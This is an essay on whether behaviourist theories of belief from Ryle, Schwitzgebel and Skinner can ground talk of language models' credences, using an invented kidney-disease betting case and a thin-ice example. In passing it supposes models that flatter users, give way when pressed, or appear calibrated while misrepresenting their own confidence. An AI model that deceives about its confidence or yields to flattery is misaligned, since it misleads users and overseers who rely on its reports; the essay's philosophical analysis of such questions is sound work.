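# Revealed belief and internal belief in language models: can behaviourism ground their credences?

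## What it means to say that a language model is 70 per cent sure

Researchers who test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often describe them as more or less confident of things. They write, for example, that a model is 70 per cent sure that a certain director made a certain film. Philosophers call such a degree of confidence a credence. Someone who attributes a credence to a language model could be describing either a pattern in the text it produces and the choices it makes, or a state inside the model that causes that pattern. Behaviourism is a family of views that explain talk of mental states in terms of behaviour and tendencies to behave. If some version of it is right about credences, the pattern is enough for a model to have a credence, and nobody needs to look inside the model to find out what it believes.

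Suppose a doctor gives a model a patient's record and asks how likely the patient is to have chronic kidney disease. The model answers 70 per cent. The doctor then offers it a bet in which it would gain two points if the patient has the disease and lose one point if not, and the model declines. A researcher also feeds the model the sentence "this patient has chronic kidney disease" and applies a probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as truth from the model's internal activity. The probe classifies the sentence as false.

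At 70 per cent, the bet is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 points on average, so the model should have taken it. More generally, a bet that wins *r* points or loses one is worth taking whenever the chance of winning is above 1/(*r* + 1), which here is one third. So if the model chooses only to maximise its average score, its refusal suggests a credence of a third or less. It might instead weight losses more heavily than gains, but for the refusal to make sense at 70 per cent, it would have to weight a lost point nearly five times as heavily as a point won.

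The patient is invented, but the mismatch is plausible. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offered nine models bets on these same terms, with kidney disease as one of the subjects. They found that weaker models often gave conflicting answers when asked in different ways, but the most capable models did so much less often.

The model's answer suggests it believes the patient is probably ill, but the bet and the probe suggest it believes he probably isn't. Or perhaps "believes" is the wrong word for any of this.

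### Belief, credence and calibration

In the philosophers' sense, to believe something is to take it to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains that this doesn't require reflection. Most people believe that they have heads, but they seldom think about it. What a person believes is a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. This matters for language models because a model works on strings of words, whereas the doctor wants to know about the patient's kidneys, however anyone phrases the question.

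Belief also comes in degrees, called credences. A credence is usually written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), so being 70 per cent sure of a proposition is a credence of 0.7. The number can suggest more precision than there is. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* discusses people who neither quite believe something nor quite fail to believe it, and the model with the kidney patient may be in a similar position.

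Calibration is one common standard for judging credences. A set of credences is calibrated if 80 per cent of the claims given a credence of 80 per cent turn out to be true, and likewise for other percentages. Testing whether the model is calibrated therefore takes many patients. Calibration does not show that the model has beliefs, since a printed table of disease rates by age could be perfectly calibrated, and hardly anyone would call the table confident.

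### How a model comes to print "70"

Strictly speaking, a language model is a mathematical function. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its output is an estimated probability, for every token in its vocabulary, that the token comes next. To produce text, a program picks one token at random, weighted by these output probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of the question "Who directed Fight Club?", where the first draw may yield "David" and the second "Fincher". Because of this random draw, called sampling, the doctor who asks the same question twice may get 70 per cent the first time and 60 per cent the second.

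The model's output probabilities measure how likely each token is to come next in a text. They are not credences about the patient, and they concern the patient's kidneys at most indirectly. When the model prints "70", the probability it assigned to that token might have been 0.3 or 0.9.

A model first learns to predict text. Its developers then put it through post-training, further training that turns it into an assistant that answers questions. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) lists habits that a model can pick up in post-training, such as how much it hedges, what it refuses to do and how readily it flatters the user. Any of these habits could affect the model's behaviour in the kidney case. It might have refused the bet because of a general reluctance to gamble, rather than because of any estimate of the patient's health.

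The kidney case requires three more terms. The context window holds the text that the model is currently working on, here the patient's record and the conversation with the doctor. An instance is a model together with the text in its context window. Strictly, the instance has the opinion about this patient, if anything does, since the same model with another conversation in its window has no information about him. Activations are the arrays of numbers that the model computes between input and output, and the probe reads these numbers.

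Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, thinks it misleading to ascribe beliefs to the bare model, a function that does nothing until somebody builds it into a larger system. He thinks the word "belief" needs fewer caveats as the system around the model grows more sophisticated. The doctor's chatbot at least answers and chooses, so it has some behaviour to discuss.

### Revealed belief and internal belief

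Revealed belief is belief understood as a pattern in what a system says and does, with no claim about what produces the pattern. The word "revealed" comes from economics. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes how economists came to distinguish the preferences people state from those they reveal when they choose, and applies the distinction to language models. Revealed belief is broader than the economists' revealed preference because it includes statements as well as choices. The model's "70 per cent" and its refusal of the bet are both part of the pattern.

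Internal belief is belief understood as a state inside a system that helps to cause what the system says and does. Many states inside a model would not qualify. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) sets out the usual requirements: the state must carry information, have content that can be true or false, be able to cause things, and play the right part in the system's workings.

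These two notions call for different research on the kidney patient. Someone studying revealed belief would gather more behaviour by rewording the question, changing the odds, and asking the model whether to order a test. Smolin and Wilder do roughly this, with 16 prompts about each case. If nearly all the answers fit a figure of 70 per cent and only the bets do not, it is sensible to describe the model as having a credence of 0.7 and an aversion to betting. Someone studying internal belief would turn to the probe, but its result of "false" would not settle the matter either, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. They would also have to show that the state the probe reads helps to produce the model's answers.

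### Evidence for belief, and what belief is

People often confuse two claims about behaviour and belief. One is that behaviour is our evidence for what others believe. The other is that believing consists in behaving, or tending to behave, in certain ways. The difference is like that between an exit poll and the votes in an election. The poll is evidence of who won, but winning consists in getting the most votes, so the poll can be wrong about the winner in a way that properly counted votes cannot.

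The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* separates a loose behaviourism, which is an attitude, from a strict one, which is a doctrine. Someone with the attitude asks for behavioural evidence before accepting any claim about a mind, and there is little to object to in that. The doctrine adds that words like "believe" are only about what people do. The entry grants that the step from the attitude to the doctrine is "short and in some ways appealing", since we learn to use these words by watching what people do. But the doctrine doesn't follow from how we learn the words, because we also learn the word "fever" from hot foreheads and thermometers, and a fever is more than a thermometer reading.

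If behaviour is only evidence of belief, the model's answer and its refusal are evidence of some further fact about what it believes, and even all its behaviour taken together could mislead. If behaviour constitutes belief, the doctor would know all there is to know about the model's beliefs about this patient once she knew everything it would say and do about the patient in every possible situation. The probe might still help her predict what the model will do next, but it could not show that the whole pattern of behaviour misrepresented what the model believes.

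Three versions of behaviourism go beyond the evidential claim. On the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's account of what mental words mean, to say that someone believes something is to say what she is disposed to do, not to report on an inner state. The psychologist B. F. Skinner looked for the causes of speech and other behaviour in a creature's surroundings and history of reward, without appeal to an inner mind. The decision theorists treat credences as numbers derived from an agent's choices.

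Researchers can also study only a model's outputs as a matter of method, without taking a view about what belief is. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) does this. It grants in a footnote that a model's internal belief may differ from its outward signs, then measures only stated beliefs and behaviour and leaves internal belief for later. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it does not support behaviourism. Skinner rejected the corresponding position in psychology. In a passage that appears under the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*, he wrote that it "was never good behaviorism", because it divides the world into public and private events and then declines to study the private ones.

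### Do researchers mean it literally?

Keeling and Street, who work at Google, argue for the *semantic claim* that scientists who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally. The scientists are stating what they take to be facts about how confident the model is, whereas engineers who say that a thermostat "wants" the room warmer are using a figure of speech. The literal reading is the default, since the sentences look like statements of fact and the scientists back them up with measurements. Keeling and Street then try to eliminate the two most obvious alternatives.

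The first alternative treats "the model is 70 per cent confident" as shorthand for an output probability. Keeling and Street reply that this would work only if scientists attributed credences solely about which token follows which, and in practice scientists attribute credences about many other things. This reply seems a little hasty. A researcher could use "70 per cent confident that the patient is ill" as a loose label for "assigns 0.7 to the token *True* after a certain prompt". The label can be about the patient even though the probability it stands for is about a token.

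Their second argument is stronger. Many of the researchers who developed these measurements say they want honest models, not just useful numbers. A doctor who can rely on the model's 70 per cent to come true 70 per cent of the time may not care whether anything lies behind it. But Stephanie Lin and colleagues, whom Keeling and Street quote, warn that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person, which would be compatible with a kind of dishonesty. This warning makes sense only if the model could have a confidence of its own for the imitation to misrepresent. It also counts against the loose label, since one cannot be dishonest about a token probability.

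This is good evidence about the researchers whom Keeling and Street quote, though Keeling and Street allow that others may speak non-literally. More writers now say that they do. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, writes of "quasi-beliefs". *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) uses "belief" for a pattern of responses that fits the predictions of a theory of belief. Smolin and Wilder test whether attributing beliefs to models helps to predict what they do, and accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models believe anything. The semantic claim is therefore best supported for the work on honesty, and weaker for everyone who now uses the word.

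A literal reading is compatible with both revealed and internal belief. Ryle thought that people literally have beliefs but denied that this was a fact about what goes on inside them. Keeling and Street go further and say that scientists have in mind real mental states that help to explain behaviour. One of their reasons is that a behaviourist would cite the model's choices as evidence, whereas scientists cite its reports and the frequencies of its answers. This counts against the decision theorists' behaviourism but not against Ryle's, since for Ryle reports are behaviour just as bets are. Their better reason is that researchers hope credences will give some insight into how a model processes a question, which a number that merely summarises its choices could not do.

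### Honesty and explanation

The choice of notion affects what people can ask of a model. In the constitution it wrote for its model Claude, Anthropic asks that Claude not convey beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". If that confidence is an internal state, the kidney model may have misled the doctor even if its figures are perfectly calibrated. If there is only revealed belief, a dishonest report must clash with the rest of the model's behaviour, such as its bets, and the doctor can check for that without examining the model's internals. But a model that kept up the same pretence in everything it said and did would then count as honest.

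Tests of honesty already rely on some view of what counts as a model's belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, distinguishes lying from error, so it must establish what a model believes before it can call a statement a lie. It defends attributing beliefs to models by citing evidence of representations inside them, but it measures revealed belief, by checking whether a model's answers stay consistent across related questions.

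The distinction also matters for explanation. Suppose the doctor asks why the model turned down the bet, and a colleague replies that it thought the patient was probably healthy. The reply sounds like a cause, but Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, points out that if a mental state just is a tendency to behave in a certain way, it cannot also cause that pattern of behaviour, since nothing causes itself. His example is Brad, whose jealousy we would ordinarily give as the reason for his jealous conduct. If the model's low credence is just its tendency to refuse such bets and give similar answers, the colleague has told the doctor that the refusal was typical. That may help her predict what the model will recommend for the next patient, but it is less useful if she wants to know what produced this refusal and what the developers would have to change to prevent another.

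## Ryle: belief as a set of dispositions

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who studied the everyday words people use about one another's minds, argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that "believes" works much as "brittle" does. We can explain why a window broke by saying that it was brittle, even though brittleness is not a second event alongside the stone's impact. On Ryle's view, the colleague likewise gave a good explanation by attributing the refused bet to the model's low credence that the patient was ill.

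### The ghost in the machine

Ryle argues against a picture of the mind that he traces to Descartes and calls, with "deliberate abusiveness", the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine. On this picture, everyone has two histories, one of what happens to their body, which anyone can observe, and one of what happens in their mind, which only they can observe. Believing that the ice on a pond is thin would then be a private event, and a friend could at best guess at it from the believer's behaviour.

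Ryle objects that teachers, magistrates and novelists describe other people's beliefs all the time, usually get them right, and know how to correct themselves when they don't. If "believes" stood for an event that only the believer could observe, nobody else could check these descriptions. He concludes that the word does not stand for such an event.

This objection has much less force against internal belief in a language model, because a model's activations are not private. A researcher can record all of them and test hypotheses about what they do.

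Ryle also says that the official picture rests on a category mistake, which means treating one kind of thing as if it were another. A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories, and then asks where the University is. He assumes that the University is another building, but it is the way everything he has seen is organised. Ryle thinks philosophers make the same mistake about belief. They see a skater warn her friends and keep to the edge, and assume that her belief must be a further, hidden item.

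The example explains what a category mistake is, but it does not show that looking for an inner belief is one. A hospital visitor who has seen the coughs and fevers can ask where the infection is without making a mistake. Ryle needs a further argument, and he gives one about a man who believes that the earth is round and silently repeats "the earth is round" to himself. Ryle says that even if we knew the man did this, we would not be satisfied that he believed it unless he also inferred, imagined, said and did many other things. If he did all those other things, we would be satisfied that he believed it even if we had good reason to think he never repeated the sentence.

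Ryle's argument applies directly to language models that write out private reasoning before they answer. If "the ice will hold" appears in that reasoning, it is one more utterance, and the model might still advise everybody to stay off the pond. The argument is weaker against a state that a probe detects, since such a state need not be an inner sentence and could cause the whole pattern of behaviour. Ryle does establish, and most defenders of internal belief would agree, that nobody could recognise the state as a belief without looking at what it leads the model to do.

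### One disposition, many ways of showing it

Calling sugar soluble means that it would dissolve if someone put it in water, even if it never leaves its packet. Ryle calls such a statement an "inference-ticket" because it entitles us to predict and explain what the sugar does. Solubility shows itself in only one way, whereas most of the dispositions that interest people in one another show themselves in indefinitely many ways. Ryle notes that Jane Austen needed a thousand different situations to convey her heroine's particular kind of pride in *Pride and Prejudice*.

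Ryle thinks the idea of a secret act of believing comes from overlooking this. A solicitor drafts wills, defends clients and witnesses signatures, but nobody sees him "solicitoring". Someone who insisted that every profession has its own special activity would have to conclude that he does it in secret.

So one performance proves very little. Ryle imagines a drunk at a chessboard who makes the one move that wrecks his opponent's plan. The spectators can tell it was luck if most of his other moves break the rules, he would not repeat the move in the same position, and he could not explain it. A single sensible sentence about ice from a language model raises the same questions, which a reader can answer by asking the model about ice in other ways.

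Ryle also distinguishes knowing something, which is an ability to get it right, from believing it, which is a tendency, like a habit or a loyalty, and may be mistaken. That is why people ask *how* someone knows something but *why* she believes it. A model's score on a medical exam is therefore closer to a measure of knowledge, in Ryle's sense, than of belief.

Ryle denies that dispositions are causes. In *Ryle's Behaviorism*, Place (1999) attributes this denial to the assumption that a cause must be an event immediately before its effect. Without that assumption, brittleness can be one cause of a glass breaking. Similarly, a model's belief can be one cause of a single refusal, though still not of the whole pattern of behaviour.

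### Thin ice

Ryle's fullest description of a belief concerns someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. She tells herself and others without hesitation that it is thin, agrees with people who say so, objects when people deny it, and draws consequences from the claim. She also tends to skate warily, shudder, dwell on possible disasters and warn other skaters. These dispositions belong together because a proper description of any of them would have to mention thin ice.

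Speech is only one of these dispositions, and the others can outweigh it. Elsewhere in the book, Ryle describes a skater who says the ice will hold but stays near the edge of the pond, calls his children away from the middle and keeps an eye on the life-belts. He has qualms about the ice, however often he repeats, even to himself, that it will hold.

Ryle was writing about people, but we can apply his list to two kinds of system. One is a text-only model, which can only reply in a chat window. The other is an agent, a model with tools, which are programs it operates by writing commands. Suppose the agent runs the bookings for a skating club and can email members, cancel sessions and order a measurement of the ice. Both systems have just read a warden's note saying that the ice is too thin.

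| What the believer tends to do | Text-only model | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tell others | Yes, when someone asks | Yes, and it can email members unasked |
| Tell itself | Only if it writes out reasoning before it answers | The same, and it may also keep notes |
| Agree with those who say so | Yes | Yes |
| Object to those who deny it | Yes, if it does not give way to the user | The same |
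| Draw consequences | Yes, in words | Yes, and it can act on them |
| Warn other skaters | Only the person in the chat | Yes |
| Skate warily | No, though it can recommend caution | No, though it can cancel the session |
| Dwell on disasters | It can describe them | The same |
| Shudder and have feelings | It has no body, and nobody knows whether it feels anything | The same |

The entry on objecting is less certain than it looks. If a model says the ice is thin but agrees that it is thick as soon as the user insists, it has a tendency to please rather than to object. To tell these tendencies apart, a tester would have to challenge the model's answer several times and in both directions.

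Wary skating is the most interesting item on Ryle's list. The agent's command to cancel a session is text that a program then carries out, so the difference between the two systems is not simply that one talks and the other acts. The skater's conduct was more telling than his words because he gave up the good ice in the middle. A text-only model can do something a little like this. If a user wants to get home before dark and asks which way to go, recommending the long way round the pond sacrifices something the user wants, while a bare statement about the ice does not.

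Ryle means that imagined disasters keep coming to mind, so an essay on drowning that the model was asked to write would be poor evidence. A better test would be to ask the model for a story about an afternoon at the pond and check whether anyone falls through the ice.

A text-only model can thus meet most of the items on Ryle's list that consist of talk, and an agent can also meet some of the practical ones. Neither clearly meets the items that involve feeling. Ryle gives no rule for how much of the list is enough for belief.

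### The circularity objection

In 1957 the philosophers Peter Geach and Roderick Chisholm raised an objection that many people still regard as decisive against this kind of behaviourism.

1. A behaviourist account should say what it is to believe something purely in terms of what the believer would do, without mentioning other mental states.
2. What a believer would do depends on what she wants and on what else she believes.
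3. So a statement such as "if she believes the ice is thin, she will keep to the edge" is true only with an added clause about her wants and her other beliefs.
4. Wants need the same treatment, and what someone with a given want would do depends in turn on her beliefs.
5. So the account never gets down to behaviour alone, and it explains belief with the help of belief.

In an example of Chisholm's, Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the railway terminal in twenty-five minutes. He will tend to go there only if he wants to pick her up and is not too confused about the way. Similarly, a skater who thinks the ice on the pond is thin, but also thinks the water underneath is ankle-deep, may skate straight across the middle, just like someone who thinks the ice is thick.

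A behaviourist might instead define belief by speech, so that to believe the ice is thin is to be ready to utter sentences that mean it is. Chisholm, in *Perceiving*, argues that this only shifts the circularity to the question of what makes a sentence mean what it does. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had suggested, roughly, that a speaker's word applies to whatever meets the condition under which he is willing to use it. But suppose that Karl, who speaks German, sees a fox, takes it for a dog and calls it "Hund". By Carnap's test, Karl's word for dogs then applies to the fox. Counting only what Karl usually says does not help, because this may be the only fox he ever meets, and then his word "Fuchs" would not apply to foxes. The behaviourist could reply that "Hund" applies to things that are as Karl *believes* a thing to be when he calls it "Hund", but this relies on the notion of belief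 he set out to define.

This part of the objection is weaker for language models than for people. Human speakers have already given English words their meanings, so we can use the meaning of "the ice is thin" to explain what a model believes without first assuming anything about the model's beliefs. This does not explain belief in general, because the words' meanings depend on human beliefs, which have not been explained in behaviourist terms. A sceptic can also still ask whether the model uses the words with their ordinary meanings or only reproduces them.

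The part about wants and other beliefs has had several replies. The simplest is that Ryle never accepted the opening premise. He says that his book is meant to correct the map of what we already know about minds, and such a map may show that belief and desire are connected. In the thin-ice passage he openly mentions a want when he says that someone who knows the ice is thin will behave in these ways if she "also cares whether it is thin or thick". This seems a fair defence of Ryle's text, although he is not consistent about it. Anyone who takes this line must also give up on replacing talk of belief with talk of behaviour.

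Functionalists define beliefs, desires and other mental states all at once, by what typically causes them, what behaviour they lead to and how they affect one another, much as the rules of chess define all the pieces together. This avoids the circularity, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, functionalism took over whatever was worth keeping in philosophical behaviourism. But on the usual reading, the functionalist's beliefs are states inside the believer that help to cause what she does, so a defender of revealed belief who adopts this reply has accepted that beliefs are internal.

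The circularity causes problems in practice, even if it is harmless in theory. Nearly every skater wants not to drown, so an onlooker can infer what a skater thinks of the ice from where she skates. Nobody knows as much about what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so the doctor could not infer a credence from the refused bet without assuming something about how much the model minds losing points.

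### Schwitzgebel's revision

Eric Schwitzgebel reworked Ryle's account in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002). He calls the cluster of dispositions that people associate with a belief its dispositional stereotype. For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, the cluster includes saying so, going to the fridge when one wants a beer, offering one to a thirsty guest, feeling surprised if the fridge is empty, and concluding that there is beer in the house. To believe that there is beer in the fridge is to match this cluster closely enough, and in the respects that matter, though no single disposition is necessary or sufficient.

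Schwitzgebel sorts the dispositions into three groups: behavioural, such as offering the beer; cognitive, such as drawing the conclusion; and phenomenal, which are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as the surprise. Most earlier dispositionalists mentioned experience with some embarrassment and promised to explain it away later. Schwitzgebel makes it central, and claims Ryle, who included the skater's shudder, as a forerunner, though a wavering one.

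Ryle wants to know when it is right to say that a particular person believes a particular thing. He can mention her other beliefs and wants in the answer because he isn't trying to reduce belief to anything else. This is also his reply to Chisholm, since explaining a belief by appeal to other beliefs is a problem only for those who hope to replace all talk of belief.

The account also allows for excuses. Joe can still believe that there is beer in his fridge if he never offers any because he is stingy, or because speaking would set off a bomb. Roughly, an excuse is good when Joe departs from the stereotype only in special circumstances and would fit it outside them.

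It is unclear whether a text-only model's failure to skate warily is excused in the same way. Incapacity is a standard excuse, and a paralysed man can believe that the ice is thin. But we excuse him because we are confident that he would keep off the middle if he could skate. We would need some basis for the same confidence about the model, and the natural way to get it is to give the model tools and watch what it does. Until someone does that, the excuse has to cover a large part of the stereotype, namely everything except talk.

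Experience raises a harder problem. Schwitzgebel discusses Galen Strawson's imaginary "weather watchers", who have opinions about the weather but cannot act on them. They still count as believers because they have the right experiences and draw the right conclusions. A language model may be nearly the reverse, with plenty of the right verbal behaviour and perhaps no experience. The 2002 account does not rule out such a model as a believer, since no item in the stereotype is strictly necessary, but the model would match the stereotype less well than a person does.

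### In-between belief

The account's main attraction is how it handles people who only partly match a stereotype. Ellen, for example, studied Spanish for four years at school. If asked whether all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, she says yes, but she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man. Geraldine sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana, and defends him when her husband brings it up. But she is afraid when her son comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and she sees through his denials.

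Schwitzgebel holds that once someone has described how Ellen and Geraldine each tend to speak, act, feel and reason, "the case is closed", and there is nothing further to know about what they really believe. The best short description depends on why one is asking. It is fair to say that Ellen believes the rule if the question is which side she would take in a debate about Spanish nouns, but not if the question is whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in Madrid.

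For the kidney patient, this means that the doctor could know everything the model says, bets and recommends, and still neither "it believes he is ill" nor "it does not believe he is ill" would be true. This would not be because she had missed something. Someone who thinks of belief as an inner representation will find this hard to accept, because on that view the model either has the representation or lacks it, however mixed its behaviour is. Schwitzgebel is relaxed about the conflict. He regards both approaches as models that are useful for different purposes, and he later developed his own into a position he calls superficialism.

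### What would make it 0.7 and not 0.8?

The dispositions described so far don't include a credence, and counting them would be the wrong way to get one. A skater with seven of ten thin-ice dispositions doesn't necessarily have a credence of 0.7. Schwitzgebel explicitly distinguishes in-between belief from middling confidence. Geraldine is quite confident in some situations that her son smokes and quite confident in others that he doesn't, which is different from being 60 per cent sure that he smokes. Somebody who is 60 per cent sure of an election result feels much the same uncertainty whenever the subject comes up. By the same reasoning, a model that flatly declares the ice thin seven times out of ten, and thick the other three, looks more like Geraldine than like a forecaster who says 70 per cent.

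Schwitzgebel describes how modest confidence shows itself, using a credence of 0.75 as his example. As a person's confidence in a proposition falls, she hesitates more before asserting it, or adds a qualification. She is less surprised if it proves false and follows up fewer of its consequences. Instead of offering his guest a beer, Joe says he will check whether there is any. This is plausible, but such behaviour only lets us rank degrees of confidence. We can conclude that Joe is less sure than he was yesterday, but we have no reason to assign him a credence of 0.7 today, or to think that the step from 0.7 to 0.8 is as large as the step from 0.8 to 0.9.

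If we added "says 70 per cent when asked" to the list of dispositions, two skaters who were otherwise alike would have different credences only because one says 70 and the other says 80. Ryle used the example of a skater who keeps promising that the ice will bear to warn against giving one kind of utterance that much authority.

A more promising idea starts from the fact that dispositions vary in strength. One pane of glass is more brittle than another if a lighter blow breaks it. Similarly, an unsure person may refuse to assert something when the penalty for being wrong is large, as Schwitzgebel observes, so one could raise the penalty until she falls silent. Suppose she gains one point for a true assertion, loses three for a false one, and gets nothing for staying silent. At a credence of 0.8 she should speak, because speaking earns her 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. At 0.7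 she should stay silent, because speaking would earn her 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2.

This disposition does separate the two numbers, but it is a bet, which is a tool from decision theory, not from Ryle. It also assumes that she cares only about points and not about anything else that speaking might bring her, so the number now depends on an assumption about what she wants. Theories of inner representation do not obviously handle degrees of confidence any better. Schwitzgebel points out that it is unclear what they should count as a representation, held with 0.4 confidence, that there is a cow in the field.

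## Skinner: belief as the strength of a verbal response

Ryle's account gives no way to tell a credence of 0.7 from one of 0.8. Skinner began with measurements, counting how often rats pressed bars in the laboratory. In *Verbal Behavior*, Skinner (1957) set out to treat human speech the same way, as behaviour that a speaker's surroundings and history make more or less likely.

### Reinforcement and strength

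In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (1959) describes the experiment that Skinner's terms come from. A hungry rat presses a bar, a food pellet drops into a tray, and the rat then presses the bar more often. The pellet is a reinforcer, something that makes the behaviour before it more likely to recur. If pellets come only when a light flashes, the rat learns to press only then, and the light has become a stimulus that controls the response. Skinner measures the strength of the response by how fast the rat keeps pressing after the pellets stop.

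The equivalent for speech is the probability that someone will say a certain thing at a certain time. In *Verbal Behavior* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2024), Skinner calls this probability the "strength" of the response. Nobody can observe it directly, so he infers it from signs such as how loudly and quickly the person speaks, whether she repeats herself, and whether she says the thing even in unlikely circumstances. He does not think the response is stored somewhere when it isn't being spoken. In another extract from the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he likens asking where an unspoken response is to asking where a knee-jerk is when the doctor isn't testing it.

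Skinner's remarks on belief are brief, and the two that Chomsky quotes are about listeners. In one, he explains a listener's "belief" by how often acting on what she hears has worked out. In the other, he says that our belief in what someone tells us is "a function of, or identical with, our tendency to act" on his words. If belief is only a function of the tendency, it could be something separate that varies with it. But if the two are identical, a skater who hears that the ice is thin and keeps to the edge has thereby believed the warning.

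Skinner discusses the speaker's confidence elsewhere, under autoclitics, which are responses to one's own verbal behaviour. A speaker who says "I think the ice is thin" uses "I think" to warn the listener that the rest is a fairly weak response. By extension, a doctor who says she is 70 per cent sure that her patient is ill is reporting the strength of her own response "he is ill". This is the natural theory of credence to build from Skinner's account, though he does not offer it as one himself.

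The problem with treating belief as the strength of a verbal response is that people seldom say the things they are surest of. A doctor is certain that her patient has a head, but the probability that she will mention it is close to zero. Skinner knew that the probability of saying something differs from the probability that it is true. An extract from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Verbal Behavior* (2026) describes scientists as evaluating whether a response is "right" or "true", by which Skinner means whether people can act on it successfully. A credence is much closer to this evaluation than to the probability of speaking.

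Ryle's account of what "believes" means could be right even if nobody ever found out what makes a skater talk and skate as she does. Skinner explains her behaviour by a history of reinforcement. This is a causal hypothesis, and experiments could refute it without refuting Ryle's account.

### Mands, tacts and intraverbals

Skinner sorts verbal responses by what controls them and pays little attention to their wording. A mand, such as "Pass the salt", is a response that has brought the speaker a particular result in the past, and that she makes when she lacks that result or wants to escape something unpleasant. A tact is a response to an object, event or property, such as saying "fox" on seeing a fox. An intraverbal is a response to other words, such as "Paris" in reply to "capital of France".

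The same words can belong to any of these kinds. A skater who hears a crack underfoot and murmurs "thin ice" has produced a tact. If she shouts "Thin ice!" to make a child turn back, it is at least partly a mand. A pupil who answers "thin ice" when his teacher asks for an idiom about taking risks has produced an intraverbal, and he may never have seen a frozen pond. A transcript would not show the difference, although only the skater's remarks suggest a belief about the ice.

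### How well the account fits language models

Strength is much easier to measure in a language model than in a person, because we can multiply the output probabilities of successive tokens to get the probability of a whole reply. If the model assigns 0.9 to "David" and then 0.95 to "Fincher", the strength of "David Fincher" at that point is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Post-training also looks Skinnerian, since the model produces answers, people or programs score them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely.

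The first stage of training fits Skinner's account less well. The model predicts the next token of a text that somebody else wrote, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next, so the model has not yet produced a response to reward. Developers also usually fix the model's parameters before releasing it. A rat eventually stops responding without pellets, but a released model keeps answering without further reward, so all its responses would be infinitely strong by Skinner's laboratory measure.

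A more serious mismatch concerns the tact. When a doctor looks at a patient's swollen ankles and says "swollen", the ankles control her response. When a text-only model reads "ankles swollen" in the record and replies that the kidneys may be failing, words control its response. Skinner's definitions therefore imply that a text-only model produces no tacts about patients or ponds. King (2024) makes a related point in *Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate*, arguing that human speech is grounded in the senses and a language model's output is not.

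This matters less for some beliefs than for others. Skinner counts most of the facts of history as intraverbals, so a schoolboy who says that Caesar was murdered is in much the same position as the model. Both are responding to words that go back to eyewitnesses. Skinner would say that events abroad have "remote" control over the envoy who reports them, and a text-only model is like somebody who has read many envoys' reports but has never left the house. That is a real handicap when the belief is about the state of the ice this afternoon. A model that accepts photographs can respond to something other than words, so its "the ice is cracked" might be a tact.

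Skinner's remarks about listeners raise the opposite worry, that his account attributes belief too easily. Klimczak, Wirsching and beim Graben (2020) designed an algorithm, based on a scheme from Skinner, for a heating system that learns what its owner's remarks mean by trial and error. The heating can only be on or off. When the owner says something new, the system switches to the other state, and it treats silence as approval. It can therefore learn to turn off when it hears "I go to grandma now". If belief in what someone says is identical with a tendency to act on it, the heating believes its owner. But it would do the same for an owner who used that sentence to mean that she was too warm. Its one way of acting on the sentence is far too little to settle what it believes, or whether it believes anything.

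### Chomsky's objections

Chomsky argues that "stimulus", "strength" and "reinforcement", as used in the laboratory, apply to almost nothing that people say. If Skinner stretches them to cover ordinary speech, Chomsky argues, they become loose substitutes for the mental words Skinner hoped to improve on.

Chomsky's best example of the problem with Skinner's term "stimulus" is a visitor who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner would say that subtle properties of the painting control the response. But the visitor might have said "Clashes with the wallpaper" or "Hanging too low", and then Skinner would have to say that some other property controlled the response. If we can identify the stimulus only after hearing the response, we cannot use it to predict the response.

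Chomsky criticises Skinner's use of "strength" more harshly. If loudness, speed and repetition are signs of strength, he argues, the way to impress the owner of a painting is to shriek "Beautiful!" at the painting repeatedly. But murmuring the word after a long silence might work just as well. Skinner also describes confirming a scientific claim as strengthening it. Taken literally, Chomsky says, this means one could confirm a theory by pointing machine guns at crowds who have been told to shout it.

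Skinner's account is partly defensible for language models. For a text-only model, the stimulus is the text in its context window before it replies. Researchers can delete a phrase and measure how the probability of each reply changes, so they don't have to invent a property of the stimulus after seeing the reply. The strength of a reply is its probability, which is an exact number. In post-training, developers decide what to reward before they see how the reward affects the model.

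Chomsky's crowd still has a close counterpart, however. Suppose a developer instructs the model to answer "the ice is thick" to every question. The probability of that answer rises almost to 1, and nobody would conclude that the developer had convinced the model of anything. So "strength" keeps its literal meaning for language models, but what it literally means is not credence. (Output probabilities have other defects as a measure of credence, but this one would be enough.)

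Chomsky discusses belief itself in a footnote, where he says that someone can firmly believe that many of Sophocles' plays are lost for good without any tendency to act on that belief. Skinner could reply that answering questions counts as acting. But then, as Chomsky points out, he must add that the person is motivated to say what she believes is true, so the definition of belief mentions belief, which is the same circle Chisholm identified.

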